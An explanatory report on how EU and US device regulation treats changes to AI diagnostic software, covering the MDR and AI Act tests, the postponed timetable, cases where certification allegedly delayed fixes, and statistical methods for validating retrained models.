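In June 2025 the coordination group and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board, which also represents the member states, endorsed MDCG 2025-6, a non-binding set of joint answers to common questions about the two laws. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a summary by a company that sells compliance templates and software, explains that "substantial modification" is an independent AI Act concept that does not automatically match a significant or substantial change under the MDR. Manufacturers therefore have to assess each change separately under each law.

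Manufacturers of medical devices need only one review for both the MDR and the AI Act, because the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of the MDR conformity assessment. According to the MDCG, manufacturers can also keep one quality system and one technical file for both laws.

Point 4.7 of Annex VII to the AI Act sets out a procedure for approving changes, but Article 43(3) does not list that point among those that apply to medical devices. Approval of a changed device will therefore follow the MDR's procedures, with the added duty in Article 43(4).

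The table applies both tests to the X-ray software, assuming that it is a Class IIb device with an MDR certificate and that the AI Act's duties already apply. The answers are interpretations, since neither law includes worked examples for AI models.

| Change | Does it need the notified body's approval under the MDR? | Is it a substantial modification under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the file reader for files that the certified design covers | No | No |
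| Install a security patch that leaves every score the same | No | No |
| Lower the alert threshold for the new X-ray units | Probably | Arguable |
| Retrain the model without a plan | Almost certainly | Probably |
| Retrain the model under a plan assessed at the start | Almost certainly | No |
| Redesign the event log so that it records less | Probably not | Probably |
| Use the software to diagnose patients, not just to sort images | Yes | Yes |

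It is arguable whether lowering the threshold for the new units is a substantial modification, because Article 15 of the AI Act requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. If the declared sensitivity is 90%, a lower threshold brings the software back to that figure. But if it also lowers specificity on those units below the declared level, the change affects compliance and requires a new assessment. The manufacturer can't settle the question until it has measured both sensitivity and specificity on the new units.

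A change to a device's event log can matter under the AI Act alone. The Act requires high-risk systems to automatically record events that help to trace risks. If a new release stopped storing the model's score for each image to save space, radiologists would see the same alerts and clinical performance would not change, but nobody could later reconstruct why the software missed a patient.

The fifth row matters most for repairs. The AI Act would let the manufacturer retrain without a new assessment, but the MDR has no matching exemption, so the notified body still has to approve the new model. Planning the change in advance would therefore save the manufacturer some work under the AI Act, but it would not get the repair to hospitals much sooner. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* that the cost and paperwork of new assessments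 often lead manufacturers to sell devices with static models. The group of five includes academic researchers, a lawyer and an employee of the device maker Philips, so some of them know the burden firsthand, and Philips has an interest in reducing it.

### The calendar after the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act's duties for high-risk medical devices were due to apply from August 2027. The European Parliament and Council postponed them to August 2, 2028, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Older guides, including MDCG 2025-6, still give the 2027 date.

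Article 43(4) of the AI Act has not been postponed, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which devices are high-risk do not take effect until 2028. Until then, only the MDR's test can delay a changed device.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| July 27, 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force |
| August 1, 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws such as the MDR |
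| August 2, 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to adopt acts limiting overlapping duties |
| December 31, 2027 | Old certificates end for Class III devices and some implants |
| January 28, 2028 | Deadline for MDR notified bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties start for medical devices |
| December 31, 2028 | Old certificates end for most other devices |
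| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities |

The acts due in August 2027 could considerably change the AI Act's test for substantial modification. The new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where the MDR already gives equal or better protection, provided that overall protection does not fall. Article 43 is not among these, so the Commission cannot use this power to remove the duty to reassess a substantially modified device. It could still narrow that duty indirectly. A change is substantial if it affects compliance with the technical requirements, and it cannot affect compliance with a requirement that no longer applies to medical devices.

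Manufacturers may not know the result until six months before the duties start. The Parliament and the Council have three months to object to each act and can extend that period by another three, so an act adopted on the last permitted day might not take effect until February 2028.

Standards are also behind schedule. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had by then published only one standard, on quality management. Without a standard for accuracy or data quality, manufacturers and notified bodies have less guidance for judging whether a change affects compliance.

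### Older devices and the AI Act

Under Article 111(2) of the AI Act, a high-risk system already on the market before the cut-off date in August 2028 comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the preamble, one unit sold before the cut-off is enough to extend this exemption to later units of the same type and model. If the design does change significantly, the full set of duties applies, including a conformity assessment.

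The AI Act has a third threshold, "significant changes in their designs", which it does not define. The wording is close to that of Article 120 of the MDR. Manufacturers may borrow the software chart from MDCG 2020-3, although the coordination group wrote it for the MDR.

The release date of a retrained model could make a large difference for the X-ray software. Suppose the manufacturer first sold the software in 2025. If it releases a retrained model in June 2028, it needs the notified body's approval under the MDR and remains outside the AI Act's high-risk rules. If it releases the same model in October 2028, it also has to meet the whole Act, including the rules on training data. It may have collected the original images years earlier without recording what those rules require. If filling the gaps took six months, about 300 more patients with a collapsed lung, or 50 a month, would go without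 an alert on the new units.

This rule gives manufacturers a reason to bring updates forward to the first half of 2028 and to delay them after that. The early updates could overload notified bodies just as the last old certificates expire. The delays are worse for patients, because a manufacturer may decide that a modest gain in sensitivity isn't worth the cost of bringing an old product under the Act. In the rule's favour, it spares unchanged devices new paperwork that wouldn't make them any safer, and lawmakers had to set a cutoff somewhere.

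Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply with the Act by August 2, 2030, even if they have not changed. Article 111 does not make clear whether a publicly owned hospital counts as a public authority. If it does, much of the diagnostic software on the European market would have to comply by then.

### The proposed reform of the MDR

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a wider reform of the MDR, COM(2025) 1023. According to Freyer and colleagues, the reform would add PCCPs to Annex IX of the MDR. A retraining plan could then satisfy both laws, and the planned retraining in the table above would need no new approval under either.

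Freyer and colleagues welcome the idea but consider it a partial solution, because a plan covers only changes that the manufacturer can predict when it applies. Changes to innovative products are often impossible to predict. From US experience, they add that the freedom a plan gives depends on how much the regulator will accept. They ask the Commission and the coordination group to specify the evidence and monitoring required for changes outside a plan, and what should lead to a reassessment.

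The Commission also wanted to move the MDR from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to products in Section B, so the move would also have removed the duty to reassess a device after a substantial modification. In the Digital Omnibus, Parliament and Council rejected the move for medical devices, though they made it for machinery, and chose the power to limit individual duties instead. Freyer and colleagues note that the option remains open in the MDR reform, so the Act's test for substantial modification might be dropped for medical devices at about the time it is due to start.

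A proposed new version of Rule 11 could exempt some software from both tests. It would put medical software in Class I by default and in a higher class if it informs or drives treatment in serious situations. Most Class I software needs no notified body and is not high-risk under the AI Act, so manufacturers could release retrained models on their own responsibility. Freyer and colleagues expect few products to benefit, because the proposed wording would put even software that only informs care in non-serious situations in Class IIa. The X-ray software would still need a notified body because it helps to decide how soon a radiologist sees a potentially fatal condition.

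The MDR exempts hospitals that build their own devices from conformity assessment if they meet certain conditions, including that no equivalent product is on sale. A hospital that meets these conditions can retrain its own collapsed-lung detector without a notified body, and according to MDCG's table, the detector would not be high-risk under the AI Act's rule for products. The proposal would give hospitals more freedom by letting them pass such devices to one another where public health or patients' interests justify it, and keep using them for ten years after a commercial equivalent appears.

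Freyer and colleagues see a risk that companies will use this route to reach patients without being assessed themselves, by supplying software that a hospital then puts into service in its own name. A draft report from the European Parliament's public health committee would loosen the rules further, by applying the MDR's safety requirements to in-house devices proportionately and by dropping the hospital's duty to publish a declaration about each device. A commercial manufacturer would then wait for approval to repair its model, while a hospital running a similar one could repair it the same week, with no outside check on whether the repair worked.

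None of this is law yet. Freyer and colleagues expect adoption in 2027 or 2028, and Parliament and Council may change the text before then.

### What a manufacturer can do now

Until the reform passes, a plan does not exempt a manufacturer in the EU from the notified body's review. The manufacturer can, however, have the original certificate cover more, for example by including several tested alert thresholds and a full specification of the image files the software accepts. This requires more testing at the start, because the notified body will want evidence for the whole range.

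For Class IIa and IIb devices, the contract with the notified body helps determine which changes need approval. Before signing, a manufacturer can ask whether the notified body will want to review every retrained model, what evidence it will expect and how long a typical supplement takes. Notified bodies may not act as consultants to their clients, so they can explain their expectations but cannot design the study. A manufacturer that knows which test is expected can run it while finishing the repair.

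It also makes sense for manufacturers to write the description of planned changes required by the AI Act's Annex IV now, even though no medical device needs one before August 2028. A device first sold after that date will need an AI Act assessment at the outset, and an older device will need one at its first significant design change. If the description is ready by then, it can form part of the initial assessment instead of being added later. The same document could serve as a draft PCCP if the MDR reform passes.

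A manufacturer that still relies on an old certificate has limited options for updating its device. Article 120 allows its pending MDR application to concern a device intended to replace the old one, so the manufacturer may be able to seek certification for a retrained model while it continues to sell the unchanged version. In the meantime, it can correct software errors, install security patches and narrow the device's use. If the old version proves dangerous for some patients, the manufacturer must take corrective action without waiting for the new certificate.

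As in the United States, a manufacturer can split a release, sending out a corrected file reader immediately while the notified body examines the retrained model.

OpenRegulatory recommends that manufacturers assess every change to a model, its data, its architecture or its intended purpose separately under the MDR and the AI Act, and write down both results. For a device already on sale, the manufacturer should also keep proof of when it sold the first unit and of that unit's exact design. From August 2028, those records may determine whether the AI Act applies to the device.

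## Cases in which certification is said to have delayed a fix

Researchers, manufacturers and a witness before the US Congress have blamed device regulation for delaying fixes to known faults. The complaint is plausible, because the FDA takes about five months on average to clear a radiology device, and notified bodies in the EU have no general deadline for deciding on a change. But a fix may also be slow because the manufacturer is still testing it, has decided that it isn't worth the money, or wrongly believes that it needs permission.

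A true case of delay by certification has to meet three conditions:

- someone knew of a specific hazard in a device already in use
- a repair existed and had passed the manufacturer's own tests
- the manufacturer held the repair back because a certification rule required it to, and not because of engineering, cost or a mistaken belief about the rule.

Suppose the maker of the collapsed-lung software spends six weeks collecting images and retraining its model, then waits five months for the FDA. Only the five months are certification delay; the six weeks are engineering, since a careful manufacturer would test a new model even without a regulator. If the company never starts retraining because it expects the review to cost too much, patients may be harmed just as much, but the cause is cost. Part of that cost comes from the law, so the effects of cost and certification overlap. Published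 accounts rarely say when a repair passed its tests, so it is hard to tell whether a manufacturer was waiting for a regulator or still working.

### How often manufacturers update AI devices

The public record suggests that manufacturers rarely retrain their models, as they probably would if certification often delayed fixes. In *Regulating AI Adaptation*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the FDA's October 2022 list of AI-enabled devices with clearances up to July 2023, and sorted the 567 authorisations into 416 distinct devices. They counted an authorisation as an update if the manufacturer had used its own earlier AI device of the same type as the predicate. By that definition, manufacturers had updated 101 of the devices (24%) at least once.

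Most of these updates added functions or marketing claims. The maker of FractureDetect, for example, extended its software from wrists to ankles, elbows and other parts of the body. A device can appear in more than one row of the table.

| Change the manufacturer reported | Devices | Share of all 416 |
|---|---|---|
| New or additional task for the model | 55 | 13.2% |
| Software, hardware or display changes outside the model | 37 | 8.9% |
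| Changed model, with no details | 22 | 5.3% |
| New type of input | 21 | 5.0% |
| New model design | 13 | 3.1% |
| Retraining on new data | 6 | 1.4% |
| New group of patients | 5 | 1.2% |

Half of the updates came within 17 months of the previous authorisation. Allowing for devices too new to have had an update yet, Wu and colleagues estimate that 20% of devices receive an update of some kind within two years and 35% within seven. The estimated share of devices that are retrained levels off at 1.7%.

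The true rate of retraining is probably higher. The study counts only changes that led to a new FDA authorisation, so it misses any that a manufacturer documented without filing. If all 22 manufacturers that gave no details had retrained their models, the share would rise to 28 of 416, or 6.7%. The data also end before the FDA published its final guidance on PCCPs. A count of this kind would miss updates made under such plans, like Fibresolve's.

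Even an exact update rate would not show why manufacturers leave their models unchanged. They may expect a slow review or be unable to afford new data, or their models may still work well.

### Recalls of AI devices

Recalls are a better guide to how many AI devices have a recognised fault. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), half of these within 458 days of authorisation. They had recalled 14 of the 664 products that consist only of software (2.1%) and 29 of the 239 that combine software with equipment (12.1%). Some of the faults in the second group were probably in the equipment, where retraining a model would not have helped.

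*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60 of 950 devices (6.3%) had recalls in the FDA's database in November 2024. Some devices had more than one recall, for a total of 182. Of these, 109 concerned errors in diagnosis or measurement. Manufacturers started 79 of the recalls (43%) within a year of clearance, about twice the proportion for 510(k) devices in general.

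At the end of the study, 108 of the 182 recalls (59%) were still open, 20 of them after more than three years. These figures are weak evidence of slow repairs, because a recall can stay open long after the repair is ready. The FDA closes a recall only when the manufacturer has made reasonable efforts to correct or remove the affected products, which includes reaching every customer.

To tell whether certification delayed any of the repairs in these recalls, a researcher would need to know when each one passed its tests, went to the FDA (if it had to) and reached hospitals. Neither study collected those dates. Lee and colleagues also left out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls. The studies suggest that about one AI device in 20 develops a formally recognised fault, but they do not show how many of the repairs had to wait for a regulator.

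### The Conficker worm in hospital computers

In spring 2009 a witness told Congress that federal rules were preventing hospitals from repairing computers infected with Conficker, a worm that spread among Windows machines and contacted its creators over the internet for instructions. The case is a detailed example of the complaint that certification delays fixes, though it did not involve AI.

The witness was Rodney Joffe, a senior vice president at the telecommunications services company Neustar and a founder of a volunteer group that tracked the worm. He gave his testimony, *Testimony of Rodney Joffe* (2009), to a House subcommittee on May 1. According to CBS News' *Feds' Red Tape Left Medical Devices Infected With Computer Virus*, he described at least 300 infected devices, all from one manufacturer, that doctors used to view scans such as MRIs. He said hospitals had to wait 90 days before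 anyone could modify the devices.

AuntMinnie's *Conficker worm highlights PACS cybersecurity issues*, published a month later, reports that Joffe had heard of the 90-day rule from the vendor by telephone and would not name the company. The researchers had first thought the machines were scanners, but they were 344 computers in picture archiving and communication systems (PACS), which store and display medical images.

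Nick Mankovich, who ran product security at Philips Healthcare, told AuntMinnie that the rule was "misinformation" and that the FDA required no such notice for security changes. He worked for a manufacturer, which would normally have gained more by blaming the regulator than by defending it. The vendor may have been thinking of the 510(k) procedure, which requires a manufacturer to notify the FDA at least 90 days before it sells a new or significantly changed device.

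The dates also weaken the claim. HealthExec's *Conficker computer virus snakes its way into medical devices* reports that Microsoft released the patch in October 2008 and that researchers noticed the infected machines around March 24, 2009. If the vendor had given 90 days' notice as soon as the patch came out, the wait would have ended by late January, about two months before researchers noticed the infection.

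By early June, ten weeks after the discovery, hospitals had cleaned all but about 50 of the 344 computers. A 90-day wait starting in late March would have lasted until late June. This is only supporting evidence, because a hospital could have removed the worm without installing the patch, or could have ignored the vendor.

Poor communication probably caused more of the delay. Joffe said that none of the hospitals his group contacted had heard about the infection from the vendor. Most were able to remove the worm once they knew about it, according to AuntMinnie's *Conficker worm invades U.K. hospital IT network*. Testing also took time. Mankovich explained that manufacturers could not install Microsoft's patches automatically because a faulty patch might stop a heart-imaging system during a procedure.

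The FDA (2009) responded on November 4 with a reminder, saying it was "aware of misinterpretation" of its rules on device cybersecurity. AuntMinnie's *FDA issues cybersecurity reminder* reports that the agency wanted manufacturers to validate security changes before installing them. According to an FDA fact sheet, manufacturers can always update a device for cybersecurity, and the agency typically does not need to review changes made solely for that purpose. The FDA had already said much the same in its January 2005 guidance for networked devices, so the vendor could have known this.

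The Conficker case therefore fails the test. The hazard was real and Microsoft's patch existed, though it is unclear whether the vendor had tested it on its workstations. No rule required the 90-day wait, but the vendor wrongly believed one did, and this hindered the hospitals as much as a real rule would have.

### The St. Jude Medical pacemakers

The case of the pacemaker firmware made by St. Jude Medical, which Abbott bought in January 2017, is harder to judge. In August 2016 the investment firm Muddy Waters and the security company MedSec publicly alleged that attackers could interfere with St. Jude's heart devices. Muddy Waters had bet that St. Jude's share price would fall, and St. Jude denied the allegations.

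In January 2017 the FDA confirmed weaknesses in the transmitter that patients kept at home to send data from their implants to their doctors. A patch for the transmitter was available the same day, so nothing in the announcement suggests that a finished repair was waiting for permission. The fix for the pacemakers themselves took longer. In August 2017 the FDA announced that it had approved new firmware for about 465,000 devices in the United States, which patients had to visit a clinic to receive.

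Pacemakers are high-risk devices, and Abbott obtained FDA approval for this firmware, so a rule may have caused some of the delay. But the announcements don't show when Abbott finished testing the firmware, and the year between the allegations and the approval also included investigation and engineering. The company's own conduct may have contributed too. In an April 2017 warning letter to Abbott, the FDA criticised St. Jude for not taking proper account of a 2014 security assessment of its defibrillators and related equipment. The case meets the first condition, but the evidence on the other two is inconclusive.

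### AI software in the European Union

True cases are more likely to come from the EU's rules for older devices. Under Article 120 of the MDR, a device on an old certificate loses its right to stay on the market if its design changes significantly. Suppose the X-ray software has an old certificate, and its manufacturer has a retrained model that finds the 50 collapsed lungs a month that the old model misses on the new units. If full certification under the MDR took another year, 600 patients would go without an alert even though a tested fix was ready.

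A national authority can prevent certification from delaying a fix by accepting the new model as part of a corrective action. The certification rule is therefore most likely to delay fixes for gradual losses of accuracy, which a manufacturer may not report as a safety problem.

Svempe (2026), in *Impact of the new European medical device regulation on digital health manufacturers*, surveyed companies that make medical software. Among respondents that had worked under the previous rules, 48.4% said the MDR had moved their product from Class I into a higher class. Article 120 applies to such software while companies still sell it under the old rules, so many companies could be affected. Svempe does not report whether any of them held back a finished repair, and Freyer and colleagues do not name a product whose repair was held back.

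*Navigating regulatory and policy challenges for AI enabled combination devices* describes a conflict between the MDR and HeartFlow's FFRct, which uses CT scans to estimate blood flow in the arteries of the heart. According to the paper, the algorithm kept evolving, so the company could not show its performance at a single point in time, which the MDR expects. The case as described involves neither a known danger to patients nor a finished repair, so it illustrates the difficulty of certifying an evolving product rather than a fix delayed by certification.

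Under the MDR, a notified body can approve changes to a certified device, and some changes do not need its approval. The 2025 debate article *Artificial intelligence for cardiac imaging is ready for widespread clinical use* includes the claim that EU regulations prevent any change to an AI system after approval, which overstates the restriction. The claim is closer to the truth for devices on certificates that predate the MDR, and the two sets of rules are easy to confuse.

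In an earlier paper, *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* (2024), Svempe points out that the MDR does not specify which changes a manufacturer must report to its notified body. A cautious company may therefore delay a fix that a less cautious competitor would release.

### What manufacturers say about avoiding updates

A manufacturer may also choose not to build a fix. Freyer and colleagues argue that new assessments often lead manufacturers to sell static models, but they give no figures or examples. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* (2026) makes the more cautious claim that gaps in the regulation "may cause" manufacturers to freeze their models.

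*A decade of review in global regulation and research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that 78% of manufacturers suspended changes to their algorithms because of recertification costs. It attributes the figure to *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* (Gerke, Babic and colleagues, 2020), but that article is an argument about how regulators should assess AI and reports no survey of manufacturers. Zhang and colleagues also cite a Chinese article from 2022. Unless the figure comes from there, it has no evidence behind it, and it is not reliable enough to use until someone traces its source.

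Gerke and colleagues wrote that manufacturers "will probably be inclined not to update" their software, because another review takes money and effort, and because a request to change a product can suggest that the current version is deficient. That is awkward if the FDA then refuses the change or takes a long time to decide. A faster review would reduce this second, commercial concern but not remove it, since a company that announces better detection of collapsed lungs on new X-ray units also tells its customers that detection on those units has been poor.

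Svempe's survey is one of the few attempts to ask companies directly. In April and May 2025 Svempe sent it to 691 addresses from the EU's device database and received 35 replies, a response rate of about 5%. Of those who replied:

- 31 companies (88.6%) said that the MDR's extra costs had a significant or severe effect on their business
- 22 (62.9%) said the same of the additional time needed
- 20 had experienced problems with notified bodies, or 69% of those that needed one
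- eight had discontinued a product because of the MDR, and ten were at least considering closing down.

Companies with complaints were probably more likely to answer, so these percentages may be too high for the industry as a whole. The survey covered medical software in general, not only AI. Svempe concludes that the MDR complicates software updates, but does not say how many companies have delayed or abandoned one. One respondent asked for an end to the five-yearly review of certificates. The results are reasonable evidence that European manufacturers find certification expensive, but only indirect evidence that this leads them to leave faults unrepaired.

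### Quick clearances and harmful updates

Other evidence suggests that certification is less of an obstacle, or a more useful one, than these complaints imply. In Wu and colleagues' data, the FDA authorised one manufacturer's update only three and a half months after authorising the previous version. The manufacturer had presumably started work on the update before the FDA cleared the previous one.

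Some companies file repeatedly. The makers of BriefCase, a family of products that move urgent scans up the reading list, submitted a change in 2020 to extend its use from radiologists to other medical professionals. In 2023 they submitted a rib-fracture version that they had retrained on more data. Another 510(k) may be a routine expense for a company with staff who regularly prepare submissions, but a small company filing its first update has to learn the process as well as pay for it.

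Wu and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows why a regulator might want to examine a retrained model. They trained models to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays from three US hospitals: Stanford Health Care, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They then retrained each model on 5,000 X-rays from one of the other hospitals and tested it on X-rays from both hospitals. The table gives the area under the curve, for which random guessing would score 0.5.

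| Original hospital | Retrained for | Result at the new hospital | Result at the original hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Beth Israel | 0.830 → 0.867 | 0.853 → 0.688 |
| Stanford | NIH | 0.823 → 0.835 | 0.853 → 0.632 |
| Beth Israel | Stanford | 0.799 → 0.821 | 0.878 → 0.717 |
| Beth Israel | NIH | 0.782 → 0.850 | 0.878 → 0.610 |
| NIH | Stanford | 0.727 → 0.809 | 0.835 → 0.739 |
| NIH | Beth Israel | 0.645 → 0.883 | 0.835 → 0.691 |

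Retraining improved performance at the new hospital in all six combinations, by 0.075 on average, but reduced it at the original hospital each time, by 0.176 on average. The loss was larger than the gain in every combination except the NIH model retrained for Beth Israel.

The experiment probably exaggerates the danger. The researchers used a standard method with fixed settings and retrained only on images from the new hospital, without mixing in older ones to limit the loss. A manufacturer could also keep the old model at the original hospital and use the retrained one only at the new hospital. Patients at both would then do at least as well as before. But if it replaced the model everywhere without testing it on the original hospital's images, a fault that had affected one hospital could easily spread to many.

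Commercial updates can have mixed results too, as the two versions of Transpara showed. Recall data give little sign that updates are a common cause of serious faults. After the other causes that Lee and colleagues list, only two of the 182 recalls remain for the category they call "postmarket changes". But manufacturers chose these causes themselves, and might describe an error that an update introduced as a diagnostic error.

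Li and colleagues looked for features of AI devices that made later reports of harm or malfunction more likely. Devices whose software or algorithm differed from that of their predicate had a 52% higher rate of a first report, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 14% lower to 170% higher, so there may be no real difference. Devices with clinical testing had a 57% lower rate, a statistically significant result. The analysis was exploratory. Because a predicate may be another company's product, the analysis also shows little about successive versions of one product. It tentatively suggests that testing a device on patients matters more than whether its software differs from its predicate's.

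### Law, cost and belief

The evidence doesn't allow anyone to put percentages on these barriers, but it does suggest where each one matters most.

Cost is probably the largest barrier to routine retraining. A manufacturer normally needs a new 510(k) both to give a model a new task and to release a retrained one, and the fee is the same. Yet manufacturers reported new tasks for 55 devices and retraining for only six. Wu and colleagues conclude that companies have a much stronger financial reason to add features than to improve the original model. A new task can attract customers, while retraining mostly improves a product that hospitals have already bought. Even if review were free, the manufacturer would still have to pay to collect images, have experts label them and run the computers.

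There are two objections to this reading. First, a company may retrain a model in a release that also adds a new task, and mention only the new task. Second, regulation adds to the burden of retraining, since the manufacturer has to prepare the submission, pay the fee and wait. An easier review would make more updates worthwhile. But if review were the main obstacle, it should also have discouraged companies from adding new tasks.

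Mistaken beliefs about when a change needs review matter most for security patches and small corrections, where the law is already lenient. The Conficker case is the clearest example, and later accounts still overstate the rules. Even Wu and colleagues write that any change to an authorised model requires a new submission, whereas the FDA's test is whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Manufacturers that read such accounts may leave a simple fault in place because they expect a review that no regulator would ask for. Clearer guidance could solve this problem without changing the law.

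The law itself can hold up a smaller group of repairs, including most retrained models without an authorised plan, design repairs to high-risk devices, and significant changes to European devices on old certificates. A manufacturer with enough money and a perfect understanding of the rules could finish one of these repairs and still not be allowed to release it. The accounts of Conficker, the St. Jude pacemakers and HeartFlow do not establish that this happened. It is most likely to happen with a model retrained for patients whom the original served badly, because the FDA's recall procedure sends repairs that need extensive testing back to ordinary review.

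## How to test a changed model

A manufacturer validates a device by testing whether it does what its label claims for its intended patients. After retraining the model, the manufacturer needs to measure its performance again, but can often use the same study design and reference standard. The device remains validated after a change if the manufacturer still has evidence for every claim on the label, including claims about patients the change was not meant to affect.

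### Superiority and non-inferiority

In a superiority test, the manufacturer tries to show that the new version is better than the old one. The starting assumption is that it is no better, and the manufacturer can reject this only if the data make it implausible. In a non-inferiority test, the starting assumption is that the new version is worse by at least a set margin. The manufacturer has to show that this is implausible, so it cannot pass just by failing to find a difference, as a study of 20 patients usually would even if one model were good and the other poor.

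The retrained collapsed-lung detector needs a superiority test on the new X-ray units, because the manufacturer retrained it to find more cases there. On the older units, where the previous version worked well, a non-inferiority test is enough.

The size of the margin is a clinical decision that depends on how many patients it affects. On the older units, which image 5,000 true cases a month, a one-point loss would cancel the gain from retraining, so the margin there should be no more than one point. A five-point margin would allow 250 extra misses a month. The FDA asks for the clinical considerations behind each pass mark but doesn't recommend a figure.

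### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the manufacturer wants to show that the retrained model's sensitivity on the new units is above 85%, which is five points below the certified 90%. It accepts a 2.5% chance of passing a model whose true sensitivity is 85%. This error rate is one-sided because it counts only mistakes in the harmful direction. The manufacturer also wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of passing a model whose true sensitivity is 90%.

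The usual formula is the normal approximation for a single proportion:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here n is the number of confirmed collapsed lungs, p is the expected sensitivity (0.90) and d is the difference between p and the lowest acceptable sensitivity (0.05). The values z₁ and z₂ come from the normal distribution: 1.96 for a 2.5% error rate and 0.84 for 80% power. The result is 2.80² × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 282.2, which rounds up to 283 cases. The model would pass if it flagged at least 251 of them.

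Hospitals see 500 collapsed lungs a month on the new units, so the cases would accrue in 17 days. A patient group that makes up 5% of cases contributes 25 a month, so the same test for that group would take about 11 months. That is more than twice as long as an average FDA radiology review, so for small groups, collecting the evidence can delay a repair more than the review does.

The answer is sensitive to what the manufacturer assumes:

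| Assumption | Cases needed | Time at 500 a month | Time at 25 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 283 | 17 days | 11 months |
| 90% power | 378 | 23 days | 15 months |
| True sensitivity is 92% | 118 | 7 days | 5 months |
| True sensitivity is 88% | 920 | 56 days | 37 months |
| Two-point margin | 1,764 | 107 days | almost 6 years |

A model that performs slightly worse than hoped needs more than three times as many cases to pass reliably, because its performance is closer to the limit.

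The formula also assumes that each case comes from a different patient, that sensitivity is the same throughout the study and that the reference standard is correct. The normal approximation is rough at high sensitivities. With 283 cases, a model whose true sensitivity is 85% would pass between 4% and 5% of the time, almost twice the intended rate. A more careful version of the formula, which uses the variability expected at 85% to set the pass mark, requires 363 cases. Collecting that many would take 22 days, or more than 14 months for the small group.

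The manufacturer can often use fewer cases by running both versions on the same images. The number needed then depends on how often the versions disagree. If they are equally good and disagree on 4% of collapsed lungs, 126 cases are enough to show non-inferiority with a five-point margin. The one-point margin for the older units would require 3,136 cases. These units image that many in 19 days, but radiologists would have to confirm every one. Showing superiority on the new units is easier because the expected gain is large. If 12% of cases are found only by the new model and 2% only by the old one, about 100 cases are enough.

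Manufacturers short of cases are tempted to widen the margin. With a ten-point margin, the small group needs only 71 cases, or about three months' worth, but a model that misses one in five of those patients could then come close to passing. It is better to collect images from more hospitals. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will choose the sample size and which high-risk groups they will test separately, but it does not prescribe a formula.

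### Using one test set for many updates

The FDA distinguishes three kinds of data. Training data build the model, tuning data help developers choose among a few trained candidates, and test data measure how well the chosen model works. Test data should be independent of the other two and should generally come from different hospitals. Otherwise a model can score well by learning features of particular images or hospitals that will not help it elsewhere.

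Confirmed cases are expensive, so manufacturers would like to use the same test set for every update. But developers learn something about the test set from each result. Suppose they test ten retrained models on the same 283 cases, and each model has a true sensitivity of 90%. Some will score higher than others by chance. If the models' errors are unrelated, the best of the ten will on average score nearly 93%. A developer who releases that model and reports its score will overstate its sensitivity by nearly three percentage points on average.

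Feng, Pennello and colleagues, who included FDA scientists, simulated a developer who exploits repeated testing on the same data (*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, 2022). They started with the best possible model, so every change made it worse. The developer proposed 50 changes, learned only whether each one passed on the same 100 test cases, and kept making changes in whichever direction had passed. Each test had a 10% error rate. In 75% of the runs, the developer got at least one inferior model approved. By the end, the area under the curve appeared from the tests to have risen by at least 0.02, but it had really fallen by 0.025 on average.

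This was close to a worst case, with a tiny test set and a developer trying to beat it. Studies of public image benchmarks are more reassuring. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes new test sets built for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two photograph collections that developers had used to test models for years. Models scored lower on the new images, but those that did better on the old test sets also did better on the new ones, so there was little sign of overfitting. However, those benchmarks have at least 10,000 test images, while a medical test set may have a few hundred positive cases.

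As a remedy, Feng and colleagues propose telling developers only whether an update passed, and splitting one error rate among all the tests. Each proposal may depend on the results so far, so 15 updates have 32,767 possible combinations of past results and current test. Dividing a 10% error rate equally among them makes each test very hard to pass. The team's methods reassign the error rate of each approved update to later tests, and account for the similarity between successive models. All of them kept the chance of approving any inferior model to 10%.

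The new methods also approved more good updates. In a second simulation, with 800 test cases and 15 opportunities to update, equal division approved an average of two updates, and its final model had an area under the curve of 0.75. The best new method approved an average of 5.5, and its final model had an area of 0.80. This method requires the developer to specify in advance exactly how it would retrain the model, and it works better the more closely the real updates follow that procedure. A manufacturer with a detailed Modification Protocol in its change control plan would already have written much of that procedure.

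Selection can mislead even when a manufacturer makes only one update. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, examined the common rule of accepting any update that improves the validation score, which uses the same data to choose the update and to judge it. Across five collections of prediction tasks, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates performed the same or worse on new data. These false improvements made up 38% to 64% of updates with an apparent gain of half a point or less, but at most 4% of those with an apparent gain of more than two points.

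Sunaryono's alternative divides the data into three parts, uses two to choose an update and the third to test it, then rotates the parts. It accepts an update only if the lower end of the estimated range for the gain exceeds a minimum. False improvements fell to 1.7% or less in every collection, and from 20% to none in a set of 12 clinical tasks. Those tasks came from only six sources, too few to establish the size of the reduction. The stricter rule also rejects small real gains, and because it judges one update at a time, it does not address losses that build up over several updates.

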